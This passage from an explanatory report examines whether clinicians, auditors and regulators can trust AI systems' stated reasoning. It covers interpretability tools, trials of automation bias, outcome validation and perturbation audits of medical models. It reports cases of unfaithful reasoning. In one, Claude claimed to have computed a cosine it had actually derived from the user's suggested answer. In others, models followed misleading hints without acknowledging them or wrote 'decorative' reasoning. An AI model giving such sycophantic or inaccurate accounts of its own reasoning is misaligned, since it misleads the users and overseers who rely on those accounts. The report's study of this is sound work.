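1. They trained a replacement model that imitates part of the original using 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a few kinds of text, and many match a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.
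2. For one prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the next word.
3. They removed the weak contributions and grouped features with similar meanings, which left a diagram small enough to read.
4. They went back to the original model, suppressed a group of features and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

The last stage is necessary because the replacement model is only an approximation, so the diagram is a hypothesis about the real one.

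The graph for 36 + 59 shows two parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and gets a final digit of 5. Together they give 95. Claude explained that it had carried the one. Its explanation is partly right, because 6 + 9 does supply the final digit, but the graph shows a rough estimate and no carrying. Claude gave this explanation after a one-word answer, so the example is stronger evidence about explanations that users request afterwards than about reasoning written before an answer.

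In the medical example, a woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. Claude had to name one other symptom to ask about, and chose visual disturbances. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, but features for it were active inside the model. Pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits bile duct disease.

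Claude's written rationale also named preeclampsia, so in this case the stated reason was one the model had used. The graph also shows how much each finding counted and which other diagnosis was active in the model. A doctor could use that to ask whether the model gave too little weight to the liver results. However, Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case and present it as a proof of concept. In another case, a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, they couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had properly compared the possible diagnoses.

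The third example is the closest to an audit. Claude had to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. (The true value, in radians, is about 0.755.) According to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Changing the user's figure changed the reasoning to match. An auditor could have found this dependence just by changing the figure, but the graph also shows how Claude used it.

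### Concepts the model doesn't write down

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model could put into words but hasn't. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model will say. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the lens uses the average

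$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

over 1,000 prompts and all later positions $t'$, including $t$ itself. Multiplying the current activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say, now or later.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the list, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed such an unstated step, the models ranked the corresponding new answer first after a swap 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. This is direct evidence that the models used the unwritten step.

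Gurnee and colleagues infer from these and other experiments that the models have something like a "global workspace", an idea from neuroscience in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate thought. They don't claim that the models reproduce the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. The swaps are informative to an auditor even without the analogy.

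Two of their experiments show why an auditor can't rely on the word list alone. In one, the model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the list whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still wrote in Spanish when it had to continue the passage. A word in the list therefore may not affect the task. In the other experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right width although no numbers appeared in the list, so the list can also miss information that the model uses. Even if nothing about the caseworker's note appeared in the list while the model drafted a refusal, the model might still have followed the note.

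### Access, labour and coverage

All of these methods require access to the model's activations, which customers of a hosted model generally can't see. Anthropic (2025) released software for drawing attribution graphs of open-weight models, but a benefits office that uses Claude would have to rely on Anthropic's own research or persuade the company to admit an outside auditor.

Anthropic also estimates that understanding a graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours each, the 299 decisions needed to rule out a failure rate above 1% would take about 900 hours, or half a year of one person's time, and a benefits file is far longer than those prompts. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The decisions an auditor could explain wouldn't be a random sample, so the auditor couldn't use them to estimate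 the failure rate for the whole office. Graphs make more sense for a few serious cases in which tests from outside the model have already found something odd.

Even a successful graph covers a small part of what the model did. It doesn't explain why the model attended to one part of the text and not another, which is why Lindsey's team couldn't say what led Claude to use the suggested 4. The Jacobian lens mostly finds concepts that fit in a single token, such as "spider", rather than longer ones such as "failure to attend without good cause".

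The methods can also give conflicting results. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested a model on credit decisions. Steering indicated that information about an applicant's race could affect the decision, but a search through the model's features found none related to race. A bank that ran only the search might have concluded that the model held no racial information. The information may be spread over too many features for the search to find. Strong steering may also produce an effect that race wouldn't have in an ordinary application.

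There is no agreed standard for passing such a test. Han and colleagues fixed their thresholds before training any probes, Cox and colleagues compared steering with random pushes, and Gurnee and colleagues counted how often the new answer came first. An auditor can adopt all three practices, but nobody has established how large an effect should stop an office from using a model.

Reading the text takes much less work, but it may become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts also worry about Astra's design, mainly because other developers might take the approach further, until people can't read a model's reasoning steps at all. An office that audits only the text therefore can't assume that it is as reliable in a new model as in the previous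 one. A refusal that doesn't mention a caseworker's note may be weaker evidence after an upgrade, even if the wording is identical. Unless the office judges the model by its results alone, it will need perturbation tests as well as the text, and whatever internal evidence the developer can provide.

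## Whether reading the reasoning helps reviewers, and whether outcome testing can replace it

A hospital could confirm that its model's reasons are sound and faithful and still find that its doctors approve bad prescriptions. It also has to test the doctors to learn whether the reasons help them.

Suppose the hospital takes 100 old cases in which specialists agree on the right prescription. The model's recommendation is right in 80 of them and wrong in 20. Paediatricians work through all 100 cases, and a random half of the doctors see the model's reasons as well as its recommendation. Each doctor either accepts the recommendation or prescribes something else. The hospital then counts the wrong recommendations each group caught and the right ones it rejected. The results in this table are invented.

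| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations caught (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 | 14 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 82 |

(The totals assume that a doctor who catches a wrong recommendation goes on to prescribe the right drug, and that one who rejects a right recommendation doesn't.)

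The reasons raise accuracy from 72% to 82%, yet they halve the number of errors caught. They make doctors more willing to accept recommendations of both kinds, and most of the recommendations are right. If $q$ is the share of recommendations that are right, $a$ the share of those that doctors accept, and $c$ the share of wrong ones that they catch, then

$$\text{accuracy} = qa + (1-q)c.$$

Here the reasons raise $a$ by 0.20 and lower $c$ by 0.30, so accuracy improves whenever $q$ is above 0.6. If the model is right 98% of the time, accuracy would rise by 19 percentage points, but the doctors would miss 70% of the model's errors.

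Whether the reasons are worth showing depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the table, showing the reasons prevents 16 needless rejections but leads to six more missed errors. If a missed error does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a needless rejection, patients are better off when the doctors don't see the reasons.

Both groups in such an experiment need identical recommendations, because otherwise better advice could explain a difference in their results. The wrong recommendations should be errors the model made itself, since planted errors may be easier to spot. Doctors who know that a fifth of the advice is wrong will probably check it more carefully than they would on a ward. The hospital should also record the doctors' decisions, because ratings of the text, such as those that clinicians and laypeople give to answers to patients' questions, mostly measure plausibility.

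### What the trials have found

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) describes an influential trial that used pictures as explanations. Clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and answered questions about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, 226 clinicians saw an AI model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Patient Safety Learning (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when clinicians saw a normal model with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw a model that the researchers had systematically biased, and adding explanations didn't restore it.

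*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews later trials with language models. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In another, on managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer than doctors without it, and they didn't clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) found that AI helped doctors whether it gave the first or second opinion, but again the doctors with AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

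These trials compared doctors with and without AI, so they can't isolate the effect of reading the AI's reasons, but they do give some evidence about whether doctors catch its errors. Doctors improve on a model's advice only if they reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. In the invented table, the model alone would be right in 80 cases, and the doctors who saw no reasons were right in fewer.

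Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) came closer to the experiment the hospital needs in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years' experience, 20 real cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. The radiologists typed in their diagnoses. A control group worked alone, and three groups received advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

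| What the radiologists saw | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over the control group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

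Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who got a diagnosis with little explanation. But Spitzer and colleagues had prompted GPT-4 separately for each format, and its step-by-step answers were right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the answers with little explanation. A radiologist who copied every answer would therefore have scored 5 points higher with the step-by-step format. The three groups' gains also follow the same order as the accuracy of GPT-4's first answers. After adjusting for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the researchers found a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.9, so the true effect could be zero.

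Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where some of them work, adds that short answers can foster misplaced confidence. Both claims may be right, but a rise in overall accuracy isn't enough to establish them, as the invented table shows. The step-by-step advice was wrong in only four cases, so even a direct count of the errors caught would depend on four patients. A cleaner trial would generate one reasoned answer per case and hide the reasoning from half the radiologists.

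In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial of automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how the trial compares physicians who receive erroneous recommendations with those who receive error-free ones. This design can measure how much harm wrong advice does, but not whether the reasons given for it add to that harm. Jabbour and colleagues varied both the quality of the advice and the presence of explanations. Repeating their design with written reasoning and the model's own mistakes would answer that question much better than the trials so far. Those trials all involved clinicians, so a court or a school would have to test its own staff.

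### Automation bias and time pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They distinguished complacency, a general tendency to rely on the machine, from adopting its advice without checking it independently, and explained both by how people divide their attention. A doctor with six patients waiting, for example, has a reason to check the machine less. The 2026 paper adds that language models' fluent explanations make them seem more credible.

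In the interview study *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about AI errors that look confident. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistake usually shows in a question they didn't ask or in the uncertainty in their voice. But a model may give a wrong answer confidently, and the junior doctor may not feel able to question it.

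*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affects medical experts' use of AI advice. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI from one side of a 25% threshold to the other. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't change that 7% rate, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The sample was too small for the planned statistical tests, so this is only a hint. A commander with minutes to approve a target may be under far more pressure than these experts were.

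The figure of 7% depends on how often the AI was wrong, because the researchers divided by all the assessments. Dividing this way also makes automation bias look almost negligible in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart, and strictly adopted an AI error in 12 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the pathologists adopted 10% of its errors.

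Those pathologists made more errors by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. According to the paper's counts, they were wrong both with and without AI in 428 observations. The AI's prediction was wrong in at most 120 of these, so in at least 308 the pathologists stayed wrong although the AI was right. An audit that looked only for automation bias would have missed these errors.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias (the Act uses the term), interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Oversight measures should match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary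 competence, training and authority. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the logging duties.

Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that reviewers must catch or require anyone to measure that share. The paediatricians in the invented table could have taken a course on automation bias, had an override button on the screen and still accepted 14 wrong recommendations out of 20. A hospital that wants evidence of effective oversight should run the experiment with as many minutes per case as its doctors have on the ward.

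### Judging a system by its results

If doctors don't reliably catch errors by reading an AI system's reasoning, a hospital might instead measure how patients fare. This is called outcome validation, and it judges a system only by its results on relevant cases.

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that understanding a model's internals provides useful evidence but shouldn't decide whether an organisation may use the model. They compare AI with surgery, where licensing relies on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the threat of losing the licence rather than on a theory of the surgeon's cognition. The comparison seems right that approval doesn't require understanding internal mechanisms, but weaker as a case for doing without stated reasons, because surgeons also have to write notes and answer questions when an operation goes wrong.

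Konrad and colleagues' other main argument is that a model's ability varies sharply between similar tasks, so regulators should approve a particular use, such as prescribing antibiotics for children with pneumonia, rather than a model in general. They cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one complex task beyond the AI's ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution.

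For each use, they ask whether six things are in place: a defined scope, outputs that someone can check, monitoring after release, a named party who is responsible, a way for affected people to obtain reasons and appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each gets a score $v_i$ of 1 or 0, and the overall result is the lowest,

$$\text{VC}_{\min} = \min_i v_i,$$

so excellent accuracy can't make up for a missing appeal route. Reasons thus survive in the scheme as something owed to the people affected, even though the model's inner workings don't have to be understood.

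The rule is demanding. Konrad and colleagues rate existing arrangements in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice, and every one scores "low" on at least one of the six. Medicine scores low on monitoring. They cite a review of 692 AI devices approved by the American regulator, the FDA, which found a prospective study for monitoring after release in the documents of only 62. A hospital that replaces explanations with measured results therefore has to collect many of those results itself.

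Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, put more weight on the harm explanations can do. An explanation can give people the illusion of understanding a system and lead them to accept its advice without checking. They sort systems by validity, meaning reliability and consistency, and by explainability. In their view, a validated diagnostic tool can be worth trusting even if nobody can explain it, while an explainable tool that hasn't passed validation is unsuitable for high-stakes work. They also write that validation mustn't become an excuse for secrecy, and want developers to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant. The paper is a policy argument and offers no new measurements.

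Tempest-Walters (2025), in *AI Epidemiology*, proposes a way to collect the results. Doctors linked smoking to lung cancer decades before anyone knew the molecular mechanism, and he wants to find unreliable AI advice the same way:

1. Software records the question, the model's answer and its justification.
2. It scores how well the answer fits the institution's guidelines and how accurate its facts and reasoning are.
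3. It compares the answer with what the professional then did, and records any difference as an override.
4. It follows the outcome, and warns the next professional if people often overrode similar answers or if accepting them led to harm.

A warning might read, "Experts overrode 71% of 3,000 similar recommendations." Professionals don't fill in any forms, and the records remain useful when the institution changes models.

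There is very little evidence for this. One ophthalmologist checked the software's summaries and scores for three cases and agreed with 17 of 18 entries. Tempest-Walters reports a reliability coefficient of 0.89 for the scores, but that number is the share of scores agreed on, eight out of nine, which isn't what the coefficient measures. He acknowledges that predicting outcomes would take more than 500 cases and has not been tested.

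Both of the method's signals, doctors' acceptance of advice and patient outcomes, also have limits. If automation bias leads doctors to accept wrong advice, the software counts that advice as reliable until patients have bad outcomes. Tempest-Walters relies on outcomes to correct such mistakes, but when a doctor overrides a recommendation, the hospital learns only how the patient did under the doctor's choice, not whether the patient would have done better on the model's advice.

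### Why professionals want reasons

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, accept that a hospital can establish a model's reliability and fairness by testing it, but argue that a doctor still benefits from knowing why the model recommends something. In their example, a doctor plans one treatment and the model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it, finds a genetic risk she had overlooked and changes her mind. In another case she might find that the model had made a rare mistake about ethnicity, and reject its advice.

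If the model gives no reasons and has a better record than she does, she faces a dilemma. Sticking with her own plan means choosing the treatment that is more likely to be wrong. Following the model means abandoning her judgement without knowing what was wrong with it. She also can't fully account for the decision afterwards, because "the accurate AI model said I should" doesn't explain why this treatment was better than the alternatives. (Lim and colleagues leave open whether that answer might sometimes be enough.)

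They also expect reasons to reduce automation bias, since a doctor who has to think about an argument is less likely to accept its conclusion without question. They cite studies in which explanations did reduce over-reliance, though the effect depended on the type of explanation and the field. The results of Jabbour and colleagues conflict with this. Lim and colleagues reply that clinicians need better explanations and more training. They may be right, but a hospital would have to test it.

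Their argument requires faithful reasons, meaning reasons that actually produced the decision. They compare a language model that writes justifications for another model's decisions to a rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend everything she does. Because the rhetorician can defend any decision well, his defence is no evidence that the decision was right. A model's own written reasoning has the same weakness until someone has tested whether it produced the answer.

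Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend a less demanding standard in *Justifiability and AI*. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it, much as they trust paracetamol without fully understanding how it works. They separate motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which make the action right. An American appeals court generally checks for legal errors and whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the judge's true motives. Explaining a model may not increase trust in it. If a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs marked down patients who drive red sports cars, learning this would rightly make people trust it less.

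This is an attractive compromise for most patients. Sound reasons support today's prescription, and the model's record is evidence that it will treat the next child well too, but only if that child resembles the children in the tests.

### A child missing from the validation data

Suppose the hospital tested its model on 3,000 children with pneumonia and found it right 98% of the time. The next patient also has phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that affects roughly one child in 10,000 in Europe. Her body can't properly break down phenylalanine, which is part of aspartame, a sweetener in some liquid forms of amoxicillin. The model recommends one of those forms.

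The chance that none of the 3,000 children had the condition is

$$0.9999^{3000} \approx 0.74.$$

To rule out an error rate above 5% for such children, the hospital would need to test about 60 of them without an error, which would mean testing around 600,000 patients in all. A score of 98% therefore gives almost no information about the error rate for children like her.

Testing a model on invented cases is easier than testing it on real patients. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, a study of the company Babylon's diagnostic system, used written case descriptions partly because covering rare diseases would otherwise require a very large trial. Its researchers warn that such results don't translate directly into accuracy with real patients. The hospital could still write 60 charts of children with phenylketonuria and see what the model prescribes, but only if someone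 thinks to check how it handles that disease.

Konrad and colleagues' approach would protect the girl if the approved scope excluded children with metabolic disorders and the software enforced it. A doctor would then prescribe without the model. But they measure scope by the share of real use that falls inside it, and one child in 10,000 barely affects that figure. In Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel's terms, the tool is valid for the tested population but unvalidated for her. They recommend human oversight as a fallback, which again depends on a doctor noticing a problem.

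Tempest-Walters's software might do worse, because it could rate the recommendation as highly reliable. The most similar cases on file are ordinary pneumonias in which doctors accepted amoxicillin and the children recovered. The software would catch the problem if its guidelines mentioned aspartame and it found the passage. Otherwise it would give no warning until doctors overrode the same recommendation for other children with this rare condition, or those children had bad outcomes.

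Reasons can help because a doctor can check them against this child without any statistics. If the model writes that it chose a sugar-free liquid to protect the girl's teeth, a doctor who knows about phenylketonuria may wonder what sweetens it. If the reasons cover only the X-ray, the allergies and the kidneys, the doctor has to notice that the phenylketonuria is missing, and a statement that the usual dose is safe may reassure the doctor instead. Babic and colleagues would need a justification that takes the girl's condition into account, which the five ordinary reasons for amoxicillin don't do. Lim and colleagues would also need the reasons to be faithful, since a model could write that it had considered the phenylketonuria when the entry had no effect on its choice.

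The hospital's software could test that directly by deleting each diagnosis in turn from a copy of the chart, rerunning the model and showing the doctor which deletions left the prescription unchanged. Many of those diagnoses would be safe to ignore, such as an old broken arm. But if phenylketonuria were among them, the doctor would know that it had probably not affected the prescription, and could check the liquid's ingredients before the child took any.

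## Auditing clinical recommendations in healthcare

Three audits used perturbation tests on medical questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading commercial models. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, most of them small. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six. All three took their questions from public collections, mostly of exam questions, so they needed no patient data and could check the models' answers against agreed ones.

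| Audit | Models | What the researchers changed in the question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afolabi and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus, Gemini Pro 2.5 | Deleted a passage the model had quoted | 10–12% of deletions changed the answer |
| Xu and colleagues | 11 open-weight models (the other three were commercial) | Altered the patient's age or sex, a symptom or its severity | After 72.9% of edits, neither the reasoning nor the answer responded |
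| Bolla and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini and five open-weight models | Deleted a clinical concept the model had cited | 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer |

These results look damning, but none of the three percentages measures faithfulness directly.

### Deleting the evidence a model cites

Afolabi and colleagues gave each model 100 questions and asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed for about one step in ten.

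In one example from Afolabi and colleagues, a six-month-old boy has repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and large bubbles containing microbes inside his white blood cells. The model diagnoses Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease of the immune system. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that bacterial infections had put the boy in hospital several times. His hair and blood cells also point strongly to the diagnosis, so the model probably had enough evidence without the infections. The researchers acknowledge that deleting one step at a time misses such combinations of evidence and gives only a lower bound.

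They also report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, which they take as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Their own figures don't support this. With ChatGPT, the average deletion spoiled 5% of the right answers and corrected 31% of the wrong ones. But ChatGPT had answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 wrongly, so that comes to about

$$92 \times 0.05 \approx 4.6 \text{ answers spoiled and } 8 \times 0.31 \approx 2.5 \text{ corrected.}$$

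The same calculation gives a net loss for the other two models. And if deleting a passage corrects a wrong answer, the passage had influenced the model, as we would expect of a faithful reason.

Bolla and colleagues used a similar test on 150 questions. In their worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium early in the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. When asked what an evaluation would most likely find, GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone. This finding fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can also cause heart defects and a cleft palate. The model cited five concepts, and the researchers removed them one at a time.

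| Concept the model cited | Did removing it change the answer? |
|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | No |
| Heart defects | Yes, to a sign of a blocked bowel |
| Mother's substance use | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Yes |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Yes |

Removing three of the five concepts changed the answer, so the explanation scored 0.60. But the case as printed mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome nor the parathyroid glands; the model inferred both. Removing their "explicit mention" should therefore have left the question unchanged, and it is unclear why the answer changed. If only concepts that appear in the case were counted, the score would be one in three.

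The model may have been unsure. When the researchers reworded the case without changing any facts, one of three versions produced a different diagnosis. The mother's lithium use is also a poor test of faithfulness, because lithium in pregnancy is associated with a tricuspid valve defect, which was one of the wrong options. A doctor could mention the lithium, set it aside and give the same answer if the case left it out.

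Unstable answers could also inflate the 23.3% figure. When Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times without changing it, the models gave their usual answer about 88% of the time on average. If answers varied as much in the deletion runs, at least 12% would have changed with nothing deleted, which is about half of the reported figure. The paper reports no control deletions to test this. Overdetermination lowers the figure, so the true share of concepts that mattered could be higher or lower.

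Instability may also explain what Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. Editing a concept the model had cited changed its answer 21% of the time when the model was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. A simpler possibility is that models' answers are less stable on the questions they get wrong, so almost any edit can change them.

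Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. This low overlap is only weak evidence against treating two agreeing models as independent confirmation, because a single model's repeated answers to the same question shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts. The measure probably counts "heart defects" and "cardiac anomalies" as different concepts.

### Changing the clinical facts

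Xu and colleagues altered facts instead of deleting them. Their software changed the patient's age or sex, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or swapped words such as "mild" and "severe". They then checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the new fact and whether the answer changed. Across 11 models and 10,615 edits, the results were:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
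|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning didn't mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

A model that kept its answer after a question was edited usually did what a doctor would have done. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, neither found that the edit had clearly changed the correct answer. This figure includes questions they considered ambiguous. The evidence against these models therefore has to come from their reasoning.

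In one example, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it correctly answered acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and again chose acetazolamide. Doctors have also used acetazolamide for the chronic form, so the answer may still be defensible, but the model reasoned about the wrong illness.

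That is clearly unsound, but it may still be faithful. The model may have overlooked the word "chronic" and answered the old question, in which case the text describes its mistake accurately. Many of the other cases in the 72.9% may be harmless. If a question asks which enzyme a drug blocks, a good explanation need not mention that the patient is now 75. The figure doesn't separate reasoning that contradicts the new fact from reasoning that omits it.

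The 16.6% is more troubling and deserves more attention than the headline figure. In these cases the edit changed the answer, but the reasoning never mentioned the changed fact. When an edit changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the new fact only about 15% of the time ($2.9 / 19.5$). This share is about the same without the two models whose answers changed most often. The model in the benefits case similarly followed a caseworker's note without citing it.

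The method for detecting mentions was crude but probably didn't create the result. It searched for the new word, or for any negative phrase when the edit was a negation. In a hand check, it found nearly all the real mentions, but only about half of those it reported were real. When a language model detected the mentions instead, the figure rose from 72.9% to 74.3%. The edits could also be unrealistic, such as changing a smoker's age from 55 to five.

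Xu and colleagues also damaged the written reasoning and let the models continue from it. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. Asking for reasoning didn't help either, and the typical open-weight model scored 0.4 points lower with it than without it. These results suggest that the models didn't need the written reasoning to answer this kind of question. The researchers call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish it from reasoning that misdescribes what did drive the answer.

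The two clinicians examined 75 of the changed answers, and both judged that 10 of them could have harmed a patient. In one, changing the patient's demographic details led the model to classify a case resembling sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as non-urgent. A hospital could check for this kind of failure without determining whether the model's reasoning is faithful.

### Misleading hints and convincing answers

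Afolabi and colleagues got their clearest result by adding a line to the question: "Hint: the correct answer is B." When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT followed it in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, and Gemini's from 87% to 13%. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint in 51% of cases, but a text search found no mention of it in ChatGPT's or Gemini's.

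The hint was more direct than most information in a patient's file, and a model trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat it as an instruction. The search also looked for the word "hint", so it would have missed a vaguer acknowledgement. Still, a referral letter can state a diagnosis just as directly, and a doctor who receives a wrong diagnosis with a fluent argument can't tell that it came from the letter. Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint.

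The researchers also showed the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B. This had little effect, and the models chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases where it was wrong. Older models were much more susceptible in the experiments by Turpin and colleagues, so an audit can't assume that a weakness found in one generation of models persists in the next.

In a separate experiment, five doctors and ten laypeople used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate the models' answers to 30 health questions from an online forum.

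| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Doctors: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Doctors: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: gives clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: easy to understand | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The laypeople found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, although the doctors rated them the least accurate. The laypeople also trusted ChatGPT and Claude almost equally (3.98 and 3.91), while the doctors saw a clear difference in accuracy. Afolabi and colleagues say the doctors' ratings assess faithfulness, but the doctors saw only the answers and couldn't know what had produced them. Their ratings are closer to a measure of soundness, and the laypeople's are closer to a measure of plausibility. The panel was small, and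 a length limit on Claude's answers may have lowered its completeness score.

### From exam questions to patient records

Most of these results come from models that a hospital would be unlikely to choose today. Xu and colleagues audited open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but saved only the answers from these commercial models, so the 72.9% figure doesn't cover them. Afolabi and colleagues tested the strongest models, but on only 100 questions, and all three models now have successors.

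Exam questions are a further problem because the writer has already chosen the relevant facts and listed the possible answers, and models may have seen public questions during training. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite work by Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's exam results only weakly predicted its results on real cases, and the ranking of models could even reverse.

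Written reasoning may also affect accuracy differently when models work with real records. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average score for 82 of the models. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6, while weaker models generally lost more. Scores fell more when the reasoning was longer, and less when it stayed close to the medical concepts in the record.

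Many of the tasks involved finding or classifying information, which may need little reasoning, and the models are no longer new. But a hospital that asks a model for written reasons so that it can audit them may get less accurate answers. It should test the model on its own records, with and without written reasons, before deciding whether to ask for them.

### Scoring the reasoning with a rubric

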